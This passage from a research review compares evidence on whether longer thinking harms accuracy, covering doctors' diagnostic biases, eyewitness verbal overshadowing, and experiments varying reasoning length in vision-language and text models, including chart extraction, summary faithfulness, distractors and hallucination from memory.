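A favoured diagnosis can also change how much weight a doctor gives to a fact. In *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney (2009) gave 84 family doctors a case that pointed partly to a heart problem and partly to a pulled muscle. Doctors who diagnosed a pulled muscle played down important facts, while those who diagnosed a heart problem treated the same facts as evidence for it. Most of the doctors were fairly or very certain of their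 diagnosis.

The doctors chose their own diagnoses, so their reading of the facts may have led to the diagnosis instead of the other way round. Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Information Distortion in Physicians’ Diagnostic Judgments*, dealt with this by planting the first diagnosis. They gave 102 family doctors three cases, each with two candidate diagnoses, such as diabetes or depression in a patient with fatigue. The experiment had these steps:

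- The doctors read facts that favoured one diagnosis and rated which was more likely.
- They then read neutral facts one at a time, rated how far each one favoured either diagnosis, and updated their belief.
- In the third case, they finally read and rated facts that supported the other diagnosis.

A control group of 36 doctors rated the same facts in random order and outside the cases, so they had no leading diagnosis to favor. The difference between the groups' ratings is called information distortion.

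The doctors tended to rate neutral facts as supporting whichever diagnosis they currently favored, especially when they believed in it more strongly. This distortion averaged 1.04 points on a 21-point scale for doctors with more than ten years in practice and 1.78 for the others. These shifts are small, but doctors who distorted more were more likely to keep their first diagnosis after seeing the contrary facts (odds ratio 1.4).

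Of the doctors who first favoured the planted diagnosis, 56% stayed with it. By then the facts supported both diagnoses equally, so staying was reasonable, but the order of the facts should not have decided the answer. In two later experiments with the same cases, only about a third of all the doctors favoured the planted diagnosis at the end, so the 56% may overstate how firmly doctors hold on to it.

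Of all these findings, information distortion comes closest to drift. A doctor who reads a neutral fact as mild support becomes more confident, and may then distort the next fact more. Each additional point of belief went with about 0.3 points more distortion of the next fact. A case with more facts gives this process more chances to repeat. But the researchers did not vary how long doctors thought about each fact, so the result does not show that thinking longer about the same facts increases distortion.

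### Whether time or an early hypothesis does the harm

An early hypothesis could lead to errors by making clinicians stop thinking too soon, or by making them spend a long time weighing competing diagnoses. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tried to find out which happens by timing 58 medical students on 12 written cases. Some versions of the cases contained a striking but misleading detail. In a case of liver cirrhosis, for example, the patient had had prostate cancer surgery five years earlier, which could lead students to diagnose a recurrence.

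| Misleading detail | Accuracy score (maximum 1) | Errors that matched the detail | Time per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 13% | 0.49 s |
| At the start | 0.11 | 33% | 0.44 s |
| At the end | 0.17 | 30% | 0.46 s |

When the misleading detail came first, students read faster and scored lowest, which fits premature closure. They had been told to work quickly and that first impressions are often correct, so the effect may be smaller in calmer conditions. When the detail came last, it misled students almost as often, but their reading time did not differ significantly from their time on cases without it. A misleading detail can therefore cause errors without making people read faster.

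Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024), in *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, tracked the eyes of 19 residents as they read 12 written cases. Each case included a diagnosis that supposedly came from a colleague. Residents gave the right diagnosis 57% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. That 37-point gap is much larger than the half-point difference between the quick and reflective groups in Canada, although the researchers had designed the wrong suggestions to be plausible.

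Residents who got the diagnosis wrong after a wrong suggestion took 71 seconds per case, about the same as residents with a correct suggestion. They looked at the facts that pointed to the right diagnosis for 3.9 seconds, compared with 4.0 seconds for residents who had a correct suggestion and got the case right. They gave the relevant facts a normal amount of attention, but the facts did not change their diagnosis. Radiologists similarly look at some nodules for a long time and still leave them out of their reports.

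Residents who overcame a wrong suggestion took the longest, at 86 seconds, and looked at those facts for 6.3 seconds. Here, correct answers were associated with more time, the opposite of what Staal and colleagues had found in 2021. This group included only 22 diagnoses, and the residents may have looked longer because they already suspected that the suggestion was wrong. Still, the opposite results make it unlikely that long deliberation is harmful in general. Residents may take longer because the case is hard and they have no good idea, or because they need the extra time to reject a wrong one.

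### Putting a face into words

Research on eyewitnesses raises a different possibility, that describing something in words makes people worse at recognising it. In a 1990 study, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Some participants then described the robber in writing, while others did an unrelated writing task. Those who wrote a description were about 25% less likely to pick the robber out of a photo lineup, an effect called verbal overshadowing.

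Later studies found a smaller effect. A 2001 meta-analysis estimated it at about 12%, which may have been too high because journals seem to have favoured positive results. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues then repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories (*Registered replication report*, 2014). Participants wrote for five minutes, did a crossword for 20 minutes and then saw the lineup. Those who had described the robber were only 4% less likely to choose him.

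The organisers had accidentally reversed two steps of the original procedure. Researchers in 22 of the laboratories repeated the experiment with the crossword first, so that participants saw the lineup soon after writing, and the effect rose to 16%. Verbal overshadowing therefore seems to be real in this task but depends strongly on timing.

It is less clear whether describing a face damages recognition or makes people more cautious about choosing anyone. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes, in *The effects of verbal descriptions on performance in lineups*, point out that both the original study and the replications used only lineups that contained the robber. A more cautious witness would choose him less often even with an equally good memory. Some later results fit the caution explanation, but *ROC analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect*, which separates memory from caution, found that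 people who had given an ordinary description were worse at telling the culprit from other faces.

Longer thinking is not the cause in either explanation. In the replications, both groups wrote for five minutes and differed only in what they wrote about. The witnesses also had to rely on memory, whereas a radiologist can look at the film again.

Verbal descriptions can help clinicians diagnose from a picture they can still see. Experts and students in an experiment by Brooks, LeBlanc and Norman gained about 20% in diagnostic accuracy when someone described the key signs in the photographs to them. But the researchers chose which signs to describe, so the result does not show that clinicians would do as well with their own descriptions.

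## Experiments that vary how long vision-language models reason

Researchers can control how long a model reasons much more closely than how long a doctor thinks. They can stop the same model at several points on the same question and ask for its answer each time, which the experiments on residents rarely came close to doing. Some reasoning usually helps vision-language models, and reasoning made answers much more accurate on questions that combine several visual judgments. But in one set of tests, later reasoning lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on questions that depend heavily on the picture. The best evidence of drift comes from a test of long output, not long reasoning, in which models copied hundreds of data points from a chart.

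### How experimenters change the length

Liu and colleagues used three methods:

- With a token budget, they capped the number of reasoning tokens, so the model had to answer once it reached the cap.
- With "Wait", they let the model reason for up to 4,096 tokens, halted it, added the word "Wait" and had it continue.
- With steering, they changed the model's hidden states, which are the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a token. They averaged the hidden states over long traces and over short traces, and took the difference between the two averages. Adding a small multiple of that difference at every layer made the model write longer traces, and subtracting it made the traces shorter.

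Early decision, which Tian and colleagues used, is a fourth method.

Each of these methods changes something besides length. A token budget can cut off a calculation partway through. Adding the word "Wait" suggests that something is wrong, so the model may change its answer because of that suggestion rather than the extra reasoning. Models also tend to write long traces on hard questions, so the difference between long and short traces used for steering may include other things the model does when a question is hard. Adding that difference on an easy question could do harm for that reason rather than because of the extra length.

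Early decision keeps the text before the cut the same, so only the later text can explain a difference between the early answer and the final one. But developers train reasoning models to answer after a complete trace, so a model may answer badly when interrupted. That would make the later reasoning look more useful than it is.

### Reasoning models and the models they came from

Liu and colleagues first compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. All eight did worse on five benchmarks of perception and hallucination. Scores fell less for models trained only by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, than for models that had first learned to imitate written examples of reasoning.

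This comparison doesn't isolate length, because the extra training changed the models in other ways too. Tian and colleagues' scores for two such models, R1-OneVision and VLAA-Thinker, are also more mixed. Both are further-trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On MMStar, whose questions require the picture, R1-OneVision scored 0.8 points below the original model and VLAA-Thinker scored 5.2 points below it. On HallusionBench, which includes visual illusions and other misleading images, they scored 2.5 and 4.7 points above it.

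Liu and colleagues then varied the length of the reasoning traces in five reasoning models. As traces got longer, accuracy generally rose and then fell, on both reasoning and perception tasks. The best length differed between tasks. Longer traces helped on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics problems with pictures, but models did best with short or moderate traces on a benchmark designed to provoke hallucinations. All the traces were fairly short, up to about 600 tokens for reasoning tasks and 300 for perception tasks.

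When the researchers kept the format of a reasoning trace but left it empty, the models did worse on both kinds of task than with reasoning of normal length. This may be partly because the models had learned to rely on having a trace.

### Scoring the balance between reasoning and perception

Because the two kinds of task have different best lengths, a test at one fixed length can flatter one model and penalise another. Liu and colleagues therefore built RH-Bench, which has 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions, and a score called RH-AUC. To compute it, they measure a model's reasoning accuracy *R* and perception accuracy *H* at several trace lengths, rescale both to run from 0 to 1, and sort the results by *R*. RH-AUC is the area under the curve of *H* against *R*, which they add up from strips between neighbouring points:

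RH-AUC = Σ (*R*ᵢ₊₁ − *R*ᵢ) × (*H*ᵢ + *H*ᵢ₊₁) / 2

A high score means that perception stays near its best while reasoning improves. Ocean-R1-7B had the highest score, 0.63, and R1-OneVision-7B had one of the lowest, 0.46. Ocean-R1-7B also wrote shorter traces, averaging 90 tokens on perception questions compared with 163 for R1-OneVision-7B, and was more accurate on both halves of the benchmark. But the two models had different training, so the shorter traces may not explain its better results.

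RH-AUC is a poor guide to how much perception a model loses, because its rescaling appears to use each model's own highest and lowest scores. If so, drops in perception accuracy from 62% to 56% and from 62% to 61.4% both become a drop from 1 to 0. This would explain why Ocean-R1-3B scored 0.53, just above ThinkLite-VL-7B's 0.52, even though ThinkLite-VL-7B was 10.5 points more accurate on perception and 4.8 points more accurate on reasoning. A developer choosing a model would do better to look at perception and reasoning accuracy at each reasoning length.

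### Cutting traces short

Tian and colleagues used early decision on three reasoning models and four benchmarks. Accuracy rose over the early part of the trace, then levelled off and sometimes fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, which have detailed or misleading pictures, accuracy ended more than two points below its peak, cancelling most of the gain from reasoning. The other two benchmarks, MathVerse and LogicVista, have simpler pictures, such as geometry diagrams.

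Tian and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the failures of one of the models, Vision-R1. It attributed 55% to perceptual errors, such as misreading a chart, and 33% to logical errors, such as a slip in arithmetic. The researchers called a failure recoverable if Vision-R1 had given the right answer when its reasoning was cut off at any earlier point. They found that 32% of the perceptual errors were recoverable, and conclude that in these cases the model was reasoning correctly until further reasoning misled it.

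This measure exaggerates the harm because an unsure model gets several chances to be right. A model that guessed afresh at each of four cuts on a four-option question would be right at least once 68% of the time, and nobody could tell in advance which cut to trust. Answers from the same trace are less independent than that, but the same problem applies. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is loose and also report results for single cuts. Stopping 20% of the way through the trace recovered 4.5% of failures, and the best single cut, at 60%, recovered 8.8%, compared with 15.4% for all four cuts together.

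Even the figure for a single cut leaves out the questions that a model gets right only by reasoning past that point. For example, a model might get 600 of 1,000 questions right with full reasoning. If stopping at 60% of the trace recovers 8.8% of its 400 failures, it gains about 35 right answers. But if the model reached 10% of its 600 right answers only after that point, stopping there also loses 60, for a net loss of 25.

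The accuracy curves include gains and losses, so the drop of about two points is a much better estimate of the harm than the 32%. That estimate may still be slightly too high, because picking the peak after seeing the results favours points that were high by luck. For most of the perceptual errors, no cut to the reasoning recovered the correct answer, which suggests that the model often misread the picture from the start.

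Tian and colleagues also tested perception during the trace more directly. They interrupted Qwen2.5-VL-7B at various points with a short statement about the picture and asked whether it was true. Half the statements were false, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model's accuracy was lower the later the interruption came, and eventually approached 50%. This decline may not reflect drift, because an unrelated statement in the middle of a calculation may simply confuse a model that has never had to judge one there. Drift that severe would also be hard to reconcile with a loss of only two points in final accuracy, or with Ma and colleagues' finding that models described the same detail about equally well at the start and end of a trace.

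### Counting what early stopping loses

*From Perception to Integration* (Xu, Tiwari and Zhang, 2026) reports the net effect of stopping reasoning early, measured on MMStar, one of the benchmarks on which Tian and colleagues saw accuracy fall. The study used four newer models whose full traces averaged 1,650 tokens, compared with fewer than 300 for Vision-R1. A learned rule determined when to stop, often after 256 tokens.

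On questions where full reasoning had finished, three of the four models lost more right answers than they gained when stopped early. Qwen3.5-4B lost a net 95 right answers across 1,233 questions, Qwen3.5-9B lost 76 across 1,257, and Gemma-4-E4B lost 11 across 1,468. Gemma-4-12B gained a net 33 across 1,293. On RealWorldQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs, the same three models had net losses and Gemma-4-12B had a net gain.

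The balance changes when the unfinished traces are included. Qwen3.5-4B failed to finish reasoning within its 6,144-token limit on 267 MMStar questions, and stopping early gained 96 correct answers on those questions. Over all 1,500 questions, stopping early therefore produced a net gain of one correct answer. Long reasoning did reduce accuracy on the 267 questions, but mostly because the model ran out of tokens before answering, which is a different problem from drifting away from the image.

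Looking only at finished traces favours full reasoning, because it excludes the questions on which full reasoning failed most obviously. Still, these results make it unlikely that the later part of a trace generally does more harm than good. They also show why a gain from early stopping is weak evidence of drift unless researchers separate wrong answers from missing ones.

### Tasks that gain and tasks that lose

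Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, gave 14 general-purpose models the same questions twice, asking them once to answer directly and once to think step by step first. On average, thinking first lowered scores by 4.6 points on visual grounding (marking where a described object is in the picture), 3.3 on questions that need outside knowledge and 4.8 on counting objects. It raised scores by 6.1 points on mathematics, 2.9 on science and 4.9 on questions about several images.

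Most tasks had 200 questions, so a change of three percentage points is about six questions per model. Averaging over 14 models reduces the randomness in their answers, but not the effect of chance on which questions the researchers drew, so the pattern across tasks is more convincing than any single figure.

The losses may have several causes. In one counting example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B listed the objects in a picture one by one and still answered seven when there were nine. The loss on knowledge questions is harder to attribute to misreading the picture alone, since these questions also depend on facts the picture doesn't contain.

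Another example shows that a right answer can hide a loss of grounding. The picture was a well-known illusion in which two tiles of the same grey look different because one lies in shadow. GPT-4.1 wrote that one tile looked much darker, then recognised the illusion and correctly answered that the colours were the same. It seems to have got the answer from memory. Accuracy scores would count this answer as a success for reasoning, but the same reasoning would have led to a wrong answer if the picture had been edited so that the tiles really differed.

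On logic and algorithmic puzzles, larger models tended to gain from thinking first, while smaller ones often did worse. Jin and colleagues also split mathematics and logic problems into visual steps, such as judging whether two shapes are similar, and textual steps, such as solving an equation. Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual steps. A long trace may therefore contain many perceptual errors because the model is bad at visual steps regardless of trace length.

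Training also matters. Five open-source reasoning models were, on average, only slightly better than the models they were built from. Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking, a commercial reasoning model, gained much more, including 24.7 points on algorithmic puzzles. Jin and colleagues suspect that the developers of the open-source models trained them too narrowly on mathematics. If so, some of the perceptual losses that Liu and colleagues found may come from the training methods available in early 2025 rather than from reasoning itself.

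### Combining several visual judgments

Reasoning helped most in Xu, Tiwari and Zhang's main experiment. They showed models a picture divided in two, with 8 to 12 partly hidden red and blue shapes on each side, and asked which side had more red circles. To answer, a model has to recognise each shape, match it with its colour, assign it to a side and compare the totals.

The models could already make similar judgments separately. Without reasoning, they averaged between 87% and 91% on four simpler tasks, such as naming the colour of a marked object or identifying a partly hidden shape, but only 58.6% on the combined task, where guessing would give 50%. With reasoning, the combined-task average rose to 75.5%.

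The pictures came in pairs that had the same shapes in the same positions, but with the colours rearranged so that the correct side changed. A model that ignores the relevant evidence may give the same answer to both pictures and get one right by luck, so the share of pairs with two right answers is a direct test of grounding.

| Model | Pictures right, no reasoning | Pictures right, reasoning | Both in pair right, no reasoning | Both in pair right, reasoning | Ran out of tokens |
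|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 58.5% | 80.0% | 26% | 67% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 94.0% | 36% | 89% | 5.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 52.0% | 73.5% | 7% | 57% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 57.5% | 54.5% | 15% | 34% | 42.0% |
| Average | 58.6% | 75.5% | 21.0% | 61.8% | 16.6% |

Gemma-4-E4B shows the difference most clearly. Without reasoning, it must have got exactly one picture right in 90 of the 100 pairs, presumably by giving the same answer to both. Reasoning reduced that to 33 pairs. Its answers came to depend much more on the picture, whereas drift would have made them depend on it less.

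Only Gemma-4-12B got fewer pictures right with reasoning, and it ran out of tokens on 84 of its 200 pictures. If none of those 84 counted as right, it was correct on 109 of the 116 it finished. The unfinished pictures may have been harder, so it might have been less accurate on them even with a larger token limit. But most of the errors with reasoning, for this model and both Qwen models, seem to be missing answers.

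Xu and colleagues also cut the finished traces at several points and asked for an answer at each. The answers became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and all four models were highly accurate by the last reasoning token. In many cases the right answer was available earlier, so some of the later reasoning was unnecessary, though not necessarily harmful.

This task involves counting, and Jin and colleagues found that reasoning hurt performance on counting. The results may differ because Xu and colleagues used newer models with a built-in reasoning mode, or because the pictures were simple computer-generated shapes. Neither experiment tests these explanations against each other.

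### Late output with the content held constant

A final answer does not show which claims in a long text were wrong. *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction* (Goel, Das and Takahashi, 2026) asked five models to write down the coordinates of every marker on a chart, so every claim could be checked. This tests long output rather than reasoning, because the models were copying points and no point followed logically from the one before. The study is therefore closer to those of long captions than to those of reasoning traces.

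The researchers counted a point as correct if its distance from a real marker was within 2% of the axis range. On scatter plots from biomedical articles, all five models were 10 to 22 percentage points less accurate in the last quarter of their output than in the first. The share of correct points fell from 61.4% to 49.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 50.3% to 27.9% for Qwen3.8 Flash.

Part of this decline came from the scoring. Human annotators had marked only some of the points in crowded areas, so a model could lose credit for correctly identifying the others. Even a perfect answer's score would have fallen by about 4 points, and the models' scores fell by 5 to 14 points more than that. On computer-generated charts, where the researchers knew every marker, scores still fell by 4.9 to 9.5 points.

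The decline might also occur because models run out of easy markers, as GPT-4o seemed to run out of facts it could recall reliably in longer biographies. To test this, Goel and colleagues looked only at outputs with no more points than the chart had. The decline remained significant in eight of nine combinations of model and prompt. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, that the models run out of markers altogether.

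The models wrote the points from left to right, so they may have been less accurate on the right side of a chart because it is harder to read rather than because they wrote it later. To check this, the researchers asked the models to write the points from right to left, but only GPT-5.6 Luna did so reliably. When it wrote the right side first, its accuracy there rose from 48.5% to 51.7%, while its accuracy on the left side fell from 60.9% to 58.2%. It was still less accurate on the right side than on the left, so both order and content seem to matter.

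For the other models, the researchers mirrored the computer-generated charts. The models write out points from left to right, so mirroring moved points from near the end of the output to near the beginning. Comparing the two versions shows how accuracy on the same points changes when a model writes them late. The table gives the results in percentage points for 100 charts with a single data series.

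| Model | Effect of writing the same points late | Effect of content from the original right side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −5.8 | −3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −5.8 | −7.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −10.3 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | −23.2 | +9.2 (not significant) |
| Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuned on charts | −23.9 | +2.2 (not significant) |

On another 200 charts, many with several data series, the effect of writing late was smaller, from 1.3 to 18.0 points, and not significant for Claude Haiku 4.5. The models start again from the left for each series, so mirroring a chart shifts its data points less within the output.

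Mirroring also moves the points to the other side of the picture, so a model that reads the right half of every picture badly would produce the same result. Reversing the order of writing avoids this problem, but it worked with only one model. Together, the two tests are good evidence that writing a point late makes it less accurate for GPT-5.6 Luna, and probably for the other models.

Some outputs failed more abruptly. Partway through, the model began repeating earlier points or filling the chart with an evenly spaced grid. This happened in 10% of GPT-5.6 Luna's outputs on real scatter plots and 71% of Qwen3.8 Flash's. In half of the affected outputs from the fine-tuned model, the failure began within the first 8% of the points.

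Asking for longer output made invented data points more common. Goel and colleagues left a rectangle empty in 60 of the computer-generated charts. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote 9 points into these empty areas under the ordinary prompt, and 651 when the prompt required at least as many points as the chart contained. Nearly all of these are ungrounded claims in the strict sense, and their format would not distinguish them from real data.

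To find out what kind of length matters, the researchers also split each chart into 12 tiles and ran the fine-tuned model on each one. Accuracy still fell within the output for each tile, from 42.5% over the first 50 points to 24.0% over points 100 to 199, even though the model had less of the chart to cover.

Goel and colleagues then began the model's answer with between 20 and 200 correct points and let the model continue. Its accuracy on the next 50 points was 57% after 20 correct points and 58% after 200. They suggest that accuracy falls with the amount the model itself has written, not with the total amount of text. That would make sense if the model's own mistakes lead to more mistakes.

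But this test was too imprecise to rule out the fall that the mirrored charts had suggested for the same model. That fall was 2.8 points for every 100 earlier points, and the test's margin of error included falls of up to 4.4. About half of the continuations also broke down into grids or repetition within the first 50 points.

Fading attention to the image is another possible cause. In the fine-tuned model, the share of attention on the image fell over the course of the output on all 50 real charts the researchers examined. Accuracy also fell as the outputs got longer. But when the researchers compared points at the same position in the output, attention to the image was almost the same for wrong points as for right ones (a difference of 0.1 percentage points, p = 0.50), so it did not predict whether a given point was correct.

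## Tests of reasoning over documents and remembered facts

If longer reasoning also pulls models away from written evidence, fading attention to an image cannot be the whole explanation. Researchers have tested this with two kinds of text task. In one, the model summarises a document and can check every claim against it. In the other, it has to recall a fact, such as the year in which a scientist won an award, using only what it learned in training. If it gets the year wrong, it has made an error of memory or should have declined to answer.

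Reasoning makes some models' summaries slightly less faithful to the source, and it more clearly hurts performance on simple questions padded with irrelevant text. When models answer from memory, longer reasoning often makes them attempt more questions, and they get many of the extra ones wrong.

### Summaries of supplied documents

In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) had GPT-5 summarise how-to articles, scientific papers and tables of results, 100 documents of each kind, at reasoning settings from minimal to high. As the setting rose, two automatic faithfulness scores fell, while two quality scores hardly changed.

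The quality scores compare the summary with one that a person wrote. ROUGE counts shared words and phrases, and BERTScore estimates how similar the two texts are in meaning. Neither uses the original document, so adding an invented detail to a summary could leave its score almost unchanged.

Both faithfulness scores compare the summary with the document. SummaC uses a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and AlignScore uses a model trained to judge whether the information in two texts matches. Neither score is the share of claims that are correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash's summaries of tables, for example, scored about 0.99 on AlignScore and 0.30 on SummaC. Both scores may also penalise free wording. Yuan and Zhang found that prompting methods that led to more rewording tended to get lower SummaC scores, so GPT-5's decline could reflect invented claims, looser paraphrase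 or both. Omissions can also go undetected, because a summary that leaves something out can still consist entirely of supported sentences. One summary in the study left out the last step in cutting a vegetable into sticks.

Yuan and Zhang repeated the test on Gemini 2.5 Flash with three limits on reasoning tokens, and the results were much less consistent.

| Token limit | News, AlignScore | News, SummaC | Papers, AlignScore | Papers, SummaC |
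|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 256 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 1,024 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.53 |

On scientific papers, the highest limit produced the worst AlignScore and the best SummaC score. At least one of these scores must reflect chance or something other than faithfulness.

The human ratings don't show whether GPT-5 became less faithful at higher reasoning settings, because the two PhD students who rated summaries compared it only with other systems. They gave GPT-5 a faithfulness score of 4.42 out of 5, compared with 3.98 for a method that first extracts key sentences. An AI judge rated both almost perfect, with 4.96 for GPT-5 and 4.99 for the other method. Of the 12 systems in the main comparison, GPT-5 at its medium setting had the highest average on both automatic faithfulness scores. The decline at higher settings is therefore a reason to test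 further, but it is weak evidence that GPT-5 invents more when it reasons longer.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, used a more direct measure. They collected 28 models' summaries of 1,800 conversations. DeepSeek-V3.2 split each summary into single facts and checked whether the conversation supported each one. The table compares models with and without reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are closely related despite their different names.

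| Model | Facts supported, no reasoning | Facts supported, reasoning | Key facts covered, no reasoning | Key facts covered, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 95.3% | 93.9% | 59.8% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 96.2% | 95.7% | 60.1% | 71.7% |
| GLM-4.6 | 95.5% | 95.5% | 57.3% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.2% | 93.8% | 55.2% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.9% | 92.6% | 50.9% | 56.8% |

Reasoning made the summaries much more complete but slightly less faithful. In Qwen3-235B's summaries, the share of unsupported facts rose from 4.7% to 6.1%, an increase of only 1.4 percentage points but almost a third in relative terms.

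These are rates per fact, so having more facts in a summary cannot by itself explain the loss. The results for Qwen3-235B also do not fit well with the idea that fuller summaries include facts that are harder to state correctly, as GPT-4o's longer biographies seemed to. Its coverage rose most on meetings, by 13 points, but faithfulness there fell by only 0.4 points. On customer service conversations, coverage rose by 8 points and faithfulness fell by 2.4 points.

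On 2,625 facts that people had also judged, the automatic checker's accuracy on supported facts and its accuracy on unsupported facts averaged 87%. Because it marked only about 5% of all facts in the benchmark as unsupported, it must have accepted nearly all the supported ones and probably missed a fifth to a quarter of the unsupported ones. Some pairs of models may differ in training as well as in whether they reason.

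Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, surveyed 312 papers and company reports on errors in text-based reasoning. They examined 58 sources on whether changes that improve a model's reasoning also make it less reliable on facts, and found no matched comparison establishing that a particular change had done both.

### Reasoning that departs from retrieved passages

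A search agent writes reasoning, sends a query to a search engine, reads the passages that come back and reasons again. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether the reasoning after each search used what the agent had found. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the passages and the reasoning that followed, and mark the reasoning as unfaithful if it ignored the passages, contradicted them or made claims they did not support.

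On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, only 56% of the reasoning steps of an agent called Search-R1 passed. The best agent, ReSearch, reached 59%. The 41–44% that failed include steps that ignored a passage as well as steps that contradicted one, because the measure counts both as failures.

Correct answers often hid the problem. On Natural Questions, a set of simpler factual questions, Search-R1 gave the reference answer 48% of the time and another agent, DeSA-7B, 47%. But 69% of Search-R1's reasoning steps passed the check, compared with 26% of DeSA-7B's. An agent can ignore a passage and still answer correctly from memory, as GPT-4.1 seemed to do with the illusion of the two grey tiles. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, a 2026 study of small reasoning models that answered questions from a supplied text, similarly found more unfaithful statements in the models'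 reasoning than in their answers.

Both findings show that reasoning can depart from written evidence too. They don't show that longer reasoning is the cause, because they compare models or parts of the output.

### Irrelevant text and longer reasoning

Longer reasoning most clearly reduces accuracy on questions that would be trivial without the surrounding text. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange", added one to five irrelevant puzzles or pieces of code, and asked how many fruits there were, to which the correct answer was always two. Inverse scaling here means that accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer.

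*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, the model was told how much to reason. In the natural version, it answered each question five times without that instruction, and its shorter attempts were compared with its longer ones. When questions included irrelevant mathematical puzzles, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer, in both versions. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% when there were five puzzles, but only in the natural version.

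The controlled version is better evidence that longer reasoning causes a change in accuracy, because selection probably explains part of DeepSeek R1's large fall in accuracy in the natural version. On logic puzzles, OpenAI's o3-mini became more accurate when told to reason more, even though its longer natural attempts were less accurate than its shorter ones. Someone who saw only the natural attempts would have wrongly concluded that it should reason less.

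Longer reasoning does seem to hurt Claude Opus 4 on the counting questions, though. Gema and colleagues read the traces and found that the reasoning often strayed into irrelevant material, turned to the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant material. The models tended to try to use everything in the prompt. That is sensible when all the information matters, but when some of it doesn't, longer reasoning gives this habit more chances to mislead.

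OpenAI's o3 was fairly robust to the ordinary mathematical distractors, but did poorly when Gema and colleagues framed the counting question as a famous paradox. With that framing, its accuracy rose as they added more distractors, perhaps because the paradox became harder to recognise. If so, the model was responding to a familiar puzzle instead of the question asked, which would be a text-only version of relying on a language prior.

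Longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks, including one that adds irrelevant sentences to school mathematics problems. In another test, models predicting students' grades relied more on misleading clues as they reasoned longer, but giving them a few worked examples largely corrected this.

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested more realistic tasks by adding irrelevant documents, old chats or misleading text written to resemble the question to 11 sets of problems. Misleading text cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 84% to 33% on questions that required combining several documents, but only from 88% to 83% on competition mathematics. When distractors were present, accuracy fell as models used more reasoning tokens. Tools such as search and a calculator helped when the input was clean but hurt when it contained distractors, because the models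 relied on what the tools returned and carried early mistakes into later steps.

The headline drop of "up to 80%" is less alarming than it sounds because it is for one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and is based on a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down. That model scored 0.8% on one set of customer service tasks. Its ordinary average across the 11 sets fell from 48% to 27%, a relative drop of 45%.

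### Answering from memory

When a model has no document to consult, longer reasoning can help only by drawing more out of what it already knows. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They counted each wrong answer as a hallucination and reported hallucinations as a share of all questions.

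For most models, more reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. On the SimpleQA test set, the hallucination rate rose by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. It fell for Grok-3 mini and a small version of DeepSeek-R1.

Most of these changes came from how often the models attempted an answer. The hallucination rate is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. Suppose a model attempts 40 of 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. If longer reasoning leads it to attempt another 20 and it gets 15 of those wrong, its hallucination rate rises from 10% to 25%, even though it also gets five more right.

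Zhao and colleagues checked this by comparing answers to the same questions at different reasoning settings. On SimpleQA, 95% of the new hallucinations gpt-oss-20b produced with more reasoning were on questions it had declined to answer at the lower setting. At most 5% were on questions it had previously answered correctly. When more reasoning kept Grok-3 mini from hallucinating, it was mainly because the model declined to answer.

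In one trace, gpt-oss-20b was asked when an AI association had honoured a researcher, and it first wrote "maybe in 2005". It then mentioned the researcher's CV and a list on the association's website, neither of which it could open, and later wrote "I am fairly sure it's 2005". The model had received no new information in between, and the year was wrong.

Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief. The family doctors who read neutral facts as support for their leading diagnosis did something similar, although they distorted real facts, whereas the model made up its support. As further evidence, Zhao and colleagues point out that gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through its traces at low effort but 17% at high effort, and recurred more often at high effort.

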